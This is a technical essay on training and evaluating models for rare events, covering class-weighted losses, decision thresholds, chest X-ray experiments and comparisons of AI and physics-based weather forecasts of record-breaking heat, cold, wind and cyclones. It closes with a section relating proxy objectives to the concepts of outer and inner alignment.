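Some researchers judge weighting by whether it raises ordinary accuracy, and by that standard it fails. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Balancing the Scales* that cost-weighted error is not *consistent* with plain error when the two costs differ, so a classifier can minimise the cost-weighted error and still make more mistakes than necessary. This happens because minimising cost requires a threshold of 1/(1 + *r*), whereas minimising mistakes requires 0.5.

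The theorem is an argument against using weights as a general remedy for rare events, but not against using them when missed events really are worse than false alarms, since people in that position accept extra false alarms on purpose.

IMMAX, a method by Cortes and colleagues, aims for the fewest mistakes overall. It sets a separate margin for each class, meaning how far a score must lie on the right side of the boundary before the loss treats the case as safely classified. In the simplest setting, where a straight boundary can separate the classes, their theory makes each margin proportional to the cube root of the number of examples in the class. A class that is 100 times as common then gets a margin 4.6 times as wide. An earlier method by Cao and colleagues would instead give the rarer class a margin 3.2 times as wide. The methods differ because Cao's group wanted the two classes to count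 equally and Cortes's group wanted every case to count equally, so which class should get the wider margin depends on what the errors cost.

The tests measured plain accuracy on images with a 100-to-1 imbalance in both the training and test data.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 95.7% | 70.1% | 51.2% |
| Class-weighted log loss | 93.3% | 63.4% | 43.7% |
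| IMMAX | 96.6% | 71.5% | 53.5% |

Weighting reduced accuracy on all three datasets, as expected. These accuracy figures don't show which model would do the least harm when missing a rare class is worse than other errors.

### Chest X-rays at 99 to 1

The most direct challenge to weighting comes from Autor and colleagues, who tested whether training on a weighted loss is the better way to reduce that loss. They trained one group of networks with a weighted log loss and another with ordinary log loss, then applied the formula for the ideal weighted output to the second group's predictions. They scored both groups on the weighted loss, which only the first group had been trained to minimise.

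Their main data were 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one of 14 diseases or no finding. In each of four experiments, they gave one disease 99 times the weight of any other class: pneumonia, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), cloudy patches in the lung (infiltration) or a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). In a fifth, they weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency. They repeated the test on everyday photographs, putting the 99-to-1 weight on the hardest class, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They trained each method five times in every experiment.

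The table gives averages over the five runs. Utility is a weighted measure of correct final classifications. Higher utility and lower loss are better.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
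| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting for the costs after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every case. Its worst run also beat the best weighted run in every case except infiltration. It reduced loss by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. The gains in utility were smaller, at 5.8% for pneumonia and 0.1% for cats, with no gain for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

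The adjustment was essential. Ordinary training with no correction scored worse than weighted training on the weighted measures.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by splitting a classifier's job into *learning* how likely each class is and *choosing* what to output based on that. Any set of predictions can be analysed this way, even if the network doesn't work in two steps. Weighting the loss makes the choosing correct, as the formula for the ideal output shows, but it can also reduce how much the loss falls when the model learns more.

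With a weight of 99 on events, a true probability of 10% becomes an output of 92%, and 50% becomes 99%. Learning to tell such cases apart barely changes the model's output, so it reduces the training loss only slightly. If only one class had any weight, the best output would be 100% for that class whatever the input, and the model would gain nothing by learning to tell cases apart.

That argument applies to probabilities between about 10% and 90%. With rare events, nearly all the probabilities are far lower. Near zero the effect reverses, as Autor and colleagues mention in passing, and a formula in a follow-up paper shows where. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives how sharply the lowest achievable loss curves at each true probability *q*. The curvature measures how much the loss falls when a model splits a group of similar cases into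 two slightly different ones. Weights multiply it by

*w*₀*w*₁/(*w*₀ + *q*(*w*₁ − *w*₀)),

where *w*₁ is the weight on events and *w*₀ the weight on non-events. If the weights average 1 and their ratio is *r*, this factor is above 1 exactly when *q* is below 1/(1 + *r*). So weighting increases the reward for fine distinctions below the alarm threshold and reduces it above. At 99 to 1, the factor is nearly 2 for probabilities close to zero and about 1/25 at 50%.

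Weighting can weaken or strengthen the reward for learning, depending on the base rate. If half of all cases are events and a model learns to separate a group with a 30% event rate from an equally large group with a 70% rate, ordinary log loss falls by 12% from its value for a constant prediction. With events weighted 99 to 1, the loss falls by only 6%. In the three-group example, where 1% of cases are events, learning the groups lowers ordinary log loss by 38%, and it lowers the weighted loss by 48% when events have a weight of 50.

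The size of the class weights matters as well as their ratio. An ideal learner responds only to the ratio, but most training adds a penalty for large parameters that doesn't grow with the weights. Gans proves that class weights are certain to reduce the value of learning at every probability only if neither weight exceeds 1. If either does, whether they reduce it has to be checked.

In the previous section, a weight decay of 0.005 stopped a two-layer model from learning the marker of the riskiest cases because the push towards learning it was only 0.0045. Giving events a weight of 50 and non-events a weight of 1 raises the push to 0.15, so the model learns the marker. Weights of 1 and 1/50 express the same cost ratio but lower the push to 0.003, so the model still does not learn it. Rescaling the weights changes the balance between the loss and the penalty, and a smaller step size does not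 undo that change. Autor and colleagues argue that rescaling achieves nothing because developers would adjust the step size to compensate, which holds for plain gradient descent without a penalty.

### How far the X-ray result reaches

Autor and colleagues picked the best epoch of each run by looking at the test data, which makes both methods look better than they would in use. This can't have created the gap for pneumonia, because adjusting afterwards had the lower weighted loss after every epoch of every run. The choice of epoch could matter more for the small differences in utility, particularly as the epoch with the lowest loss was not always the one with the highest utility.

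Those differences are also based on few images. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training X-rays, and at that rate the test set would contain about 55 cases. Autor and colleagues note that utility depends heavily on single images when a class is rare and has a large weight. Repeating the training five times averages out chance variation in training, but not in which pneumonia images ended up in the test set, unless each run used a new split.

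It is also unclear whether weaker rewards for learning caused the gap. If they did, the gap should be widest where 99-to-1 weights overshoot most. Among the four X-ray classes, they overshoot most for infiltration, the most common at 10.5%, but infiltration had the smallest gap and pneumonia, the rarest, had the largest.

Noise may explain that pattern better. With about 190 pneumonia images for training and batches of 16, roughly one batch in 20 contains a pneumonia image. When one does, that image has more than six times the weight of the other 15 combined, so the training steps become erratic. The training procedure also cut the step size whenever the weighted loss on a small validation set stopped falling, and that loss is unreliable because it depends on some 27 pneumonia images. Other researchers had developed these standard settings for ordinary training.

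Autor and colleagues consider a statistical explanation of this kind, based on the classical result that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. They reject it mainly because it implies that unweighted training should do better even without the later adjustment, which it didn't. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because unadjusted outputs are estimates of the true probability and would score badly on a weighted loss even if the network had learned everything there was to learn.

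The weights and the number of classes are the bigger limits on applying these results to most rare-event problems. The experiments with a chosen cost ratio all used 99 to 1, so they don't show whether a weight of 5 or 10 does any harm. All of them had at least ten classes. In earlier work, three of the four economists trained networks only to separate pneumonia from everything else. They found an effect in the same direction that was statistically significant but small in practical terms, and they conclude that the harm grows with the complexity of the task. The pneumonia result is the better guide for a model that predicts only event or non-event.

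Autor and colleagues also cite Vanderschueren and colleagues, who found in a 2022 comparison that taking the costs into account at all matters more than whether this happens during training or classification. That fits the small effect in the two-class pneumonia experiment.

### Where asymmetric training has helped

Barnes and Henn (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Addressing misclassification costs in machine learning through asymmetric loss functions*. They work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on finding defects in the patterns printed on computer chips, where passing a defective part costs far more than rejecting a good one. Because manufacturers don't publish their costs or images, Barnes and Henn used public image data and tried a wide range of cost ratios and thresholds. They compared networks trained with versions of focal loss that treat the two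 classes differently against networks trained with ordinary and class-weighted log loss.

One of the new losses gave the lowest total cost at a threshold of 0.5 whenever the cost ratio was 16 or more. The asymmetric losses gave costs 15% to 40% lower than class-weighted log loss over part of the range of cost ratios, at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5.

A calibrated model would need a threshold of about 0.06 at a cost ratio of 16, and 0.015 at a ratio of 64. The savings appear at much higher thresholds, where a loss that raises the scores of possible defects has an obvious advantage. They are evidence that the loss matters a great deal when the threshold is fixed near 0.5, but not that the networks learned more about defects than an unweighted network with a suitable threshold would have.

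Some organisations have to use a fixed threshold, and Gans treats this as the main reason to put costs into training. In his model, if weighting makes the learned probabilities less informative, training without weights is at least as good for every user, whatever their costs. But that assumes users apply the right threshold, and people who find probabilities hard to use may not. If users of the three-group model have a cost ratio of 50 but act only when the predicted probability reaches 50%, training with a weight of 50 cuts their costs by almost two thirds. That saving would outweigh some loss of information. The advantage disappears if someone can build the right threshold into the software, and a weighted model is awkward to share between users with different cost ratios.

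Narasimhan and Menon provide stronger evidence for asymmetric training because they did test their logit-adjusted losses against corrections made after training. Their losses compared favourably on image tasks with several classes, where the aim was to protect the worst-recognised class or to control how often the network predicted each class. Their result and the X-ray study's can both be true, since the networks and goals differed. Their result does rule out a general rule that costs should never enter the training loss.

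Unweighted training with a threshold of 1/(1 + *r*) is the sensible starting point because it is simple and the costs can change later without retraining. Developers with enough computing time can also tune the weight *w* like any other training setting. They would train models with several values of *w*, including 1, and set each model's threshold at *w*/(*w* + *r*) or tune it on held-out data. They would then keep the model with the lowest operational cost on that data. Weighting can help a simple or slow-learning model detect the rare class, and adjusting the threshold avoids counting the cost ratio twice.

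## Squared error and record-breaking weather

Many AI weather models forecast a quantity, such as Friday's temperature, rather than a probability like the classifiers in the earlier sections. A rare event occurs when that quantity passes some limit. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which can be well below a record that has a real chance of being broken. In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether AI models are worse than physics-based ones at forecasting record-breaking weather. Much of the disagreement is about how heavily a miss should count relative to a false alarm.

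### Ten equally likely temperatures

Suppose the July record at some place is 40°C, and ten temperatures are equally likely on a particular day: 34, 35, 36, 36, 37, 37, 38, 39, 41 and 42°C. Two of the ten would break the record, so the chance of a new one is 20%. A forecaster has to give a single number, *x*. Its expected squared error is

average of (*x* − *y*)² = variance of *y* + (*x* − mean of *y*)²,

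where *y* is the actual temperature. The variance doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best *x* is the mean, 37.5°C.

Under absolute error, the best forecast is instead the median, here 37°C. Raising *x* by a tenth of a degree adds 0.1 to the error for every outcome below it and subtracts 0.1 for every outcome above it. These effects balance when half the outcomes lie on each side.

Both forecasts are well below the record. Forecasting 41°C instead would raise the expected squared error from 5.85 to 18.1 and the expected absolute error from 1.9 to 3.7. Yet anyone whose cost ratio *r* is above 4 should prepare for a record, because the 20% chance of one then exceeds the threshold of 1/(1 + *r*).

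A user can't recover the 20% chance of a record from the forecast alone, because on another day the possible temperatures might all lie between 37 and 38°C, which could give the same mean of 37.5°C with no chance of a record. Lowering the alarm threshold from 40°C to 37°C would trigger an alarm on both days. A lower threshold works well only if the spread of outcomes is similar from day to day.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how misleading the choice of error measure can be. He simulated a volatile asset price for 100,000 days. A "statistician" who knew how the price behaved forecast its true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The price's median was less than half its mean, so absolute error penalized very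 low guesses only lightly. Gneiting argues that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast should say beforehand which error measure will apply or which feature of the distribution they want.

Physics-based models calculate how the atmosphere will develop from its current state, and a single run gives one possible future rather than the mean or median of the possibilities. If a run amounted to a random draw from the ten temperatures, it would forecast a record 20% of the time, which is the right frequency. But its expected squared error would be 11.7, twice that of forecasting the mean.

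### Records that fell in 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Many meteorologists consider HRES the leading physics-based model. The records come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Each record is the most extreme value for one calendar month in one land grid cell outside Antarctica from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied most of the AI models' training data.

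In 2020, 162,751 cases broke a heat record, 32,991 a cold record and 53,345 a wind record. Each case is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many of them.

The AI models mostly did better than HRES across all weather in 2020. GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors at most lead times (the time between the forecast and the weather it describes), and all three models had smaller wind errors at nearly all of them. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short ones. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the old record. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2018 data and concluded that the models struggle to extrapolate beyond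 their training data.

A perfect forecast of the mean would also show part of this pattern. In the ten-temperature example, the forecast is 37.5°C, but the average outcome on record-breaking days is 41.5°C, so the forecast is 4 degrees too low on those days. Counting only days above 41°C increases the shortfall to 4.5 degrees. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in general form. Underestimates that grow with the margin are therefore not enough to show that a model can't extrapolate.

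### Scoring only the days when a record fell

Measuring errors only on record-breaking cases leaves out every false alarm. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the consequence with three simulated forecasters. One knows the true mean for each case, one always forecasts the long-run average, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the true mean.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
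|---|---|---|
| True mean | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist has by far the largest error overall and the smallest on extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*: if people judge forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. Forecasters can face severe pressure to predict disaster. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists to prison for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

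In the ten-temperature example, if a forecaster's errors counted only on record-breaking days, the best forecast would be 41.5°C every time, however small the chance of a record. This is the limiting case of class weighting, in which false alarms carry no penalty and the ratio of miss to false-alarm penalties is infinite.

The dilemma doesn't fully explain HRES's advantage. Lerch and colleagues found that it arises when outcomes are hard to predict. When the signal is strong, the honest forecaster scores better on extreme cases too. HRES's advantage was largest at short lead times, when weather is easiest to predict. Zhang and colleagues also knew of the problem and ran checks that count false alarms. At the same catch rate, HRES's record forecasts were false less often than GraphCast's.

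Being a single run cannot by itself explain HRES's smaller error on records either. On the two record-breaking outcomes in the example, a random draw has an expected squared error of 22.1, compared with 16.25 for the mean. There must be another cause, such as HRES having better information, HRES tending to overpredict extremes, or the AI forecasts falling short of the ideal mean.

A better way to emphasise extremes is to keep all the cases and change what the score measures. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) applies the Brier score to whether the outcome will exceed a given limit, then adds up the results over every possible limit. Its threshold-weighted version adds up only the limits above a chosen level, such as the old record. It still penalises a forecaster who gives a high probability to a record that doesn't fall. In the simulation, the extremist's threshold-weighted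 score was 0.575, while the forecaster who knew the true mean scored 0.018. But the forecaster who knew only the long-run average scored 0.019, so this score may barely reflect real differences in knowledge.

### The same forecasts under different scores

In October 2026, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of score had mattered. Their paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, a newer AI model. They used forecasts for 2022, made one to ten days ahead, and checked all four models against ECMWF's operational analysis, which is its best estimate of the weather at the time each forecast starts.

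HRES generally had the lowest squared error when only record-breaking cases were scored, as before. On a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora generally had the lowest error. The counts of heat records help explain this reversal.

| Model | Share of heat records missed | Share of forecast records that were false alarms | Records forecast per 100 that occurred |
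|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 |

HRES forecast 50% more heat records than occurred, while the AI models forecast far too few. For cold and wind records, HRES forecast about the right number, and the AI models again forecast too few.

The threshold-weighted squared error favours the more cautious models because it penalises a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If the forecast is one degree below the record and the outcome is one degree above it, the miss adds 1 to the score. The reverse, a false alarm, adds 3. If the chance of a record is *p* and these are the only possible forecasts and outcomes, forecasting the record gives the lower expected score only when 3(1 − *p*) < *p*, or *p* > 75%. A user would want that threshold only if a miss were a third as harmful as a false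 alarm.

Biegert and colleagues warn against reading the threefold penalty as an economic cost ratio. The penalty arises because the score still rewards forecasts of the mean. At *p* = 75%, the mean outcome is half a degree above the record, halfway between the record and a forecast one degree above it. The penalties also vary with the size of the error. Even so, Biegert and colleagues note that the score may not suit people for whom a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm.

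The counts also show which cost ratios favour which model. For every 100 heat records, HRES had 46.9 misses and 99.0 false alarms, and Aurora had 73.2 misses and 11.2 false alarms. HRES is cheaper when

46.9*r* + 99.0 < 73.2*r* + 11.2, that is, when *r* > 3.3.

The same sum for the other records gives lower break-even points.

| Per 100 records | HRES: misses | HRES: false alarms | Aurora: misses | Aurora: false alarms | HRES cheaper when *r* exceeds |
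|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47 | 99 | 73 | 11 | 3.3 |
| Cold | 49 | 43 | 65 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Wind | 62 | 62 | 90 | 5 | 2.0 |

Scoring only record-breaking cases is equivalent to setting *r* to infinity, while the threshold-weighted squared error behaves roughly as if *r* were below 1. These values lie on opposite sides of the break-even point, so it isn't surprising that the two scores favour different models.

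These break-even points were calculated from pooled results, and Biegert and colleagues don't calculate them. The counts combine lead times from one to ten days, so the break-even point for tomorrow's forecast may differ a good deal from the one for next week's. The counts also come from a single year, in which neighbouring grid cells often broke records in the same heatwave.

More importantly, the calculation assumes that people raise an alarm only when the forecast passes the old record. An Aurora user with a cost ratio of 10 would do better to raise it at forecasts somewhat below the record. The comparison with HRES would then depend on how well each model's forecasts separate record-breaking cases from the rest.

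### Splitting a score into calibration and discrimination

To answer that question, Biegert and colleagues split each model's average score into three parts:

score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

*Uncertainty* is the score for always forecasting the long-run average. It depends only on the weather, so it is the same for every model. Finding the other two parts requires recalibrating the forecasts, which means replacing each one with the average outcome that followed similar forecasts, while keeping the forecasts in the same order. *Discrimination* is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the long-run average, and *miscalibration* is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones.

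The three-group model from the earlier sections (90,000 cases at 0.2%, 9,000 at 4% and 1,000 at 46%) shows why the split is useful. The table gives total Brier scores over all 100,000 cases. The overconfident version cubes the odds of every probability.

| Model | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Total | Cost at *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups, exact probabilities | 990.0 | 216.4 | 0 | 773.6 | 18,180 |
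| Lower two groups merged | 990.0 | 204.5 | 0 | 785.5 | 27,540 |
| Three groups, overconfident | 990.0 | 216.4 | 20.8 | 794.4 | 27,540 |

The last two models have the same cost for a user with *r* = 50. Recalibration would reduce the overconfident model's cost to 18,180 but would not help the merged model. The overconfident model is therefore the better of the two to repair, even though it has the worst Brier score of the three.

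For record-breaking weather, Biegert and colleagues found that the models had similar discrimination, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. The models differed mainly in miscalibration, and HRES's rose sharply with lead time. HRES's poor result on the threshold-weighted squared error therefore doesn't mean that its forecasts contained less information about coming records. Part of its miscalibration arises because the test compares each forecast with the average outcome that follows it, and a single run of a physics-based model isn't meant to match that average.

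A forecast gets credit under this measure of discrimination only when the recalibrated forecast, which is still a mean, passes the record. In the ten-temperature example the mean is 37.5°C, which falls short of the record, so knowing that the chance of a record was 20% rather than zero would earn no credit. That knowledge matters to people for whom a missed record is much worse than a false alarm.

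Biegert and colleagues also used a score without this gap. They converted each forecast into a probability distribution, under the rule that a higher forecast must never lower the probability of exceeding any limit, and then applied the threshold-weighted CRPS. On this score, HRES no longer led consistently. Aurora and GraphCast beat it on cold records at medium and long lead times, and for wind records the differences between models shrank as the lead time grew. Biegert, Allen and colleagues had earlier applied the same method to forecasts for 2020 in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). They found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative about extremes in most settings, including at thresholds set by past records.

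That result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that HRES separated records from other weather better than GraphCast did in the same year, but the methods differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues checked HRES against the operational analysis and the AI models against ERA5, while the potential-score method recalibrates each model separately at every grid point, using the same forecasts that it then scores. With only 702 forecasts per grid point and very few records among them, this fitting probably makes every model look better than it would on new weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues also caution that these scores don't show what recalibration would achieve for future records.

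### Forecasting the probability directly

Newer AI weather models produce many possible futures, called an *ensemble*, and the share that break a record is used as the probability of a record. Physics-based forecasters have long done the same by running their model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions. Comparing an AI ensemble with a physics-based one avoids matching a mean against a single run.

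*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The physics-based ensemble was tested with and without a standard statistical correction for past errors in its average and spread. The forecasts covered land temperatures in 2022 up to five days ahead, with the operational analysis as the reference.

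| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

(The ranges in the last column cover the different lead times.)

The last column matters at every cost ratio. If no member of an ensemble reaches the temperature that occurred, the ensemble may still give some probability to a record, but it gives none to a day that hot. If no member passes the old record, the estimated probability of a record is zero, so the forecast will not trigger an alarm at any threshold above zero.

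The physics-based ensemble's main weakness was that its members were too similar to one another, and most of the unexpected temperatures were warmer than forecast. Heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as its probabilities implied. The statistical correction removed most of the difference in the last column, which suggests that much of the problem was miscalibration. The correction didn't close the gap in Brier scores, so the AI models' advantage seems to go beyond calibration.

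The choice of reference data affects these results. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking heat cases and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, while the AI models still scored better at three and a half days. Both AI models were trained on the operational analysis as well as ERA5, and many of the records they forecast appeared only in the operational analysis.

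Measurements from 5,778 weather stations offer a more independent check, although both reference datasets draw on them. The AI models again did better against these measurements, with Brier scores for heat records 7–10% lower at three days and 16–19% lower at three and a half days. Even so, 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

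The results show that AI training doesn't inevitably produce poor forecasts of record heat. The finding that older, single-number AI models forecast too few records still holds. Wessel and colleagues also tested only temperature, in a single year, and temperature is smoother and easier to forecast than wind or rain.

### Cold, wind and storms

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind. They tested four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast) on 2022 weather over land, using a coarser grid and lead times of two to ten days. The table shows how much each AI ensemble improved on the physics-based ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS, with ERA5 as the reference.

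| Record | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% better | 2–10% better |
| Cold | 34–41% better | 9–17% better |
| Wind | Three models 16–19% better, GenCast-mini 29% worse | Three models still better, GenCast-mini still worse |

The models' advantage looks at least as large for cold as for heat, but it is less robust to the choice of reference data. Two of the four models lost it at some lead times when the operational analysis replaced ERA5. The advantage is even more doubtful for wind, because U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 fell behind the physics-based ensemble at long lead times for wind speeds far beyond the old record.

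The average score can also improve mainly through cases that matter less to people who mostly fear misses. WeatherNext 2's score for heat records two days ahead was 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's, but about 99% of that gain came from giving less probability to records that didn't happen. This reduces false alarms, but someone who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm would gain less from it than the 21% suggests. For the most extreme cold, by contrast, all four AI models did better on the records that occurred.

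Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the single-number forecasts for 2020. In forecasts of heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the true temperatures came from ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they came from the operational analysis. For observed wind records, HRES had the smallest errors with either reference. Zhang and colleagues' wind result is therefore more robust than their temperature result, although it still comes from scoring only the cases in which a record was broken.

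AI models show a clearer weakness in forecasting the winds of tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 of these storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

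Squared error can't be the whole explanation, because neither model is trained to forecast a single mean. GenCast learns to generate samples of future weather, and FGN is trained on the CRPS, a proper scoring rule. The training data are a more likely cause. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, notes that ERA5 understates how intense these storms are. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on the operational analysis. A proper scoring rule rewards a model for matching the distribution in its data, so if the data make storms too weak, a model that matches them will too.

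A correction after training can remove much of this error. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) corrected the single-forecast version of AIFS, ECMWF's AI model. In 2025, AIFS's errors in maximum wind speed averaged 28.9 knots (about 54 km/h). Nearly all of this error was underestimation, with forecasts too low by 28.8 knots on average (the bias). A second model, trained on past storms to predict AIFS's errors, reduced the average error to 10.8 knots and the bias to 1.9 knots. The second model also received up-to-date observations of each storm, so it did more than recalibrate the forecasts.

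Rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, remains difficult to predict. Allen and colleagues gave these cases double weight during training, and the correction cut the average error on them from 71.1 to 20.9 knots. The corrected forecasts were still 19.5 knots too low on average. Official forecasts by the US National Hurricane Center, which people produce with the help of several models, were 19.7 knots too low on the same cases. Even an ideal forecast of the mean would be somewhat too low here, because the comparison includes only storms that did intensify rapidly.

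## When the proxy is optimised well and the goal still fails

A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity that a developer optimises in place of the real goal. In the three-group example (90,000 cases at 0.2%, 9,000 at 4% and 1,000 at 46%), the real goal is a low operational cost, and the proxy might be the error rate or log loss. Some failures happen because training optimises the proxy badly, while others would remain or get worse even if training optimised it perfectly. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, sort failures in a similar way. Rare-event prediction is simple enough that we can test their categories with arithmetic.

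### Would a better optimiser help?

Imagine an ideal optimiser that always finds the lowest possible value of its objective.

A model trained to minimise the error rate never raises an alarm here, because that policy makes the fewest errors. For a user to whom a missed event costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the policy has a total cost of 50,000, compared with 18,180 for the best policy. The fault lies in the objective, since the optimiser did minimise the error rate.

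If the objective is log loss and the model is flexible enough, the ideal optimiser finds the exact probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, there will still be no alarms, but more training can't help, so the fault must be in the decision rule.

Stopping training too early is a different problem. After 100 steps, the two-number model gave the riskiest cases a probability of 2.4% instead of 46%, an error that a better optimiser would have corrected.

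| Failure | Would an ideal optimiser cure it? | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the error rate leads to no alarms | No | The objective |
| The probabilities are right but the threshold is 0.5 | No | The threshold |
| Training stops before the model learns the rare class | Yes | The optimiser or the training time |
| Weight decay suppresses a useful feature | No | The penalty |
| The model memorises a handful of events | No | The data |
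| The model can't separate all three groups | No | The model or the class weights |

The weight decay penalty is part of what training minimises, though developers usually think of weight decay as a training setting. An ideal optimiser would suppress the feature even more reliably, so by this test the penalty belongs to the objective. An ideal optimiser could also make memorising worse, because the model would fit the training cases even more closely.

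However, the objective and the optimiser are not fully independent. In the chest X-ray experiments, networks trained on a weighted loss did worse on that loss than networks trained without weights and adjusted afterwards. This could not happen with an ideal optimiser and unlimited data, so the problem came from the optimisation or the data, even though changing the loss was enough to fix it.

### Outer and inner alignment

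*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced two terms that many alignment researchers now use. *Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches what the programmers want. *Inner alignment* applies to a trained model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. The model is inner-aligned if that objective matches the training objective.

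Their example of an inner failure is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

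Training a classifier on its error rate when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm is a clear failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment hardly applies to classifiers. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are optimised to make few errors but generally do not optimise anything themselves. They compare such systems to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, without running any search. A model that learns the rare class slowly also differs from the agent in the maze, because it does badly on rare events even in training, whereas the agent does well in training and goes wrong only when its surroundings change.

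*Outer vs inner misalignment* uses a looser definition of inner misalignment that doesn't require a model to have an internal objective. It separates failures caused mainly by incorrect training rewards from those caused mainly by *inductive biases*, the tendencies that determine how a model generalises beyond its training data. A network that learns every rare photograph in its training set but misclassifies 98% of new ones would probably count as an inner failure under this definition, because its training labels were correct.

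Autor and colleagues use a similar pair of terms with different meanings, neither of which refers to goals inside the model. They call a system *externally* aligned if the training loss, together with the decision rule applied afterwards, gives people the best expected outcome. They call it *internally* aligned if training on a loss produces the model that does best on that loss.

| Term | What it compares | In the three-group example |
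|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | The training objective and the programmers' goal | Fails for the error rate at *r* = 50 |
| Inner alignment | The objective inside a model and the training objective | Does not apply, as the classifier has no objective inside it |
| External alignment | The finished system's decisions and people's interests | Holds for exact probabilities at a threshold of 1/51, fails at 0.5 |
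| Internal alignment | The trained model and the best model by the same loss | Fails if training stops too early |

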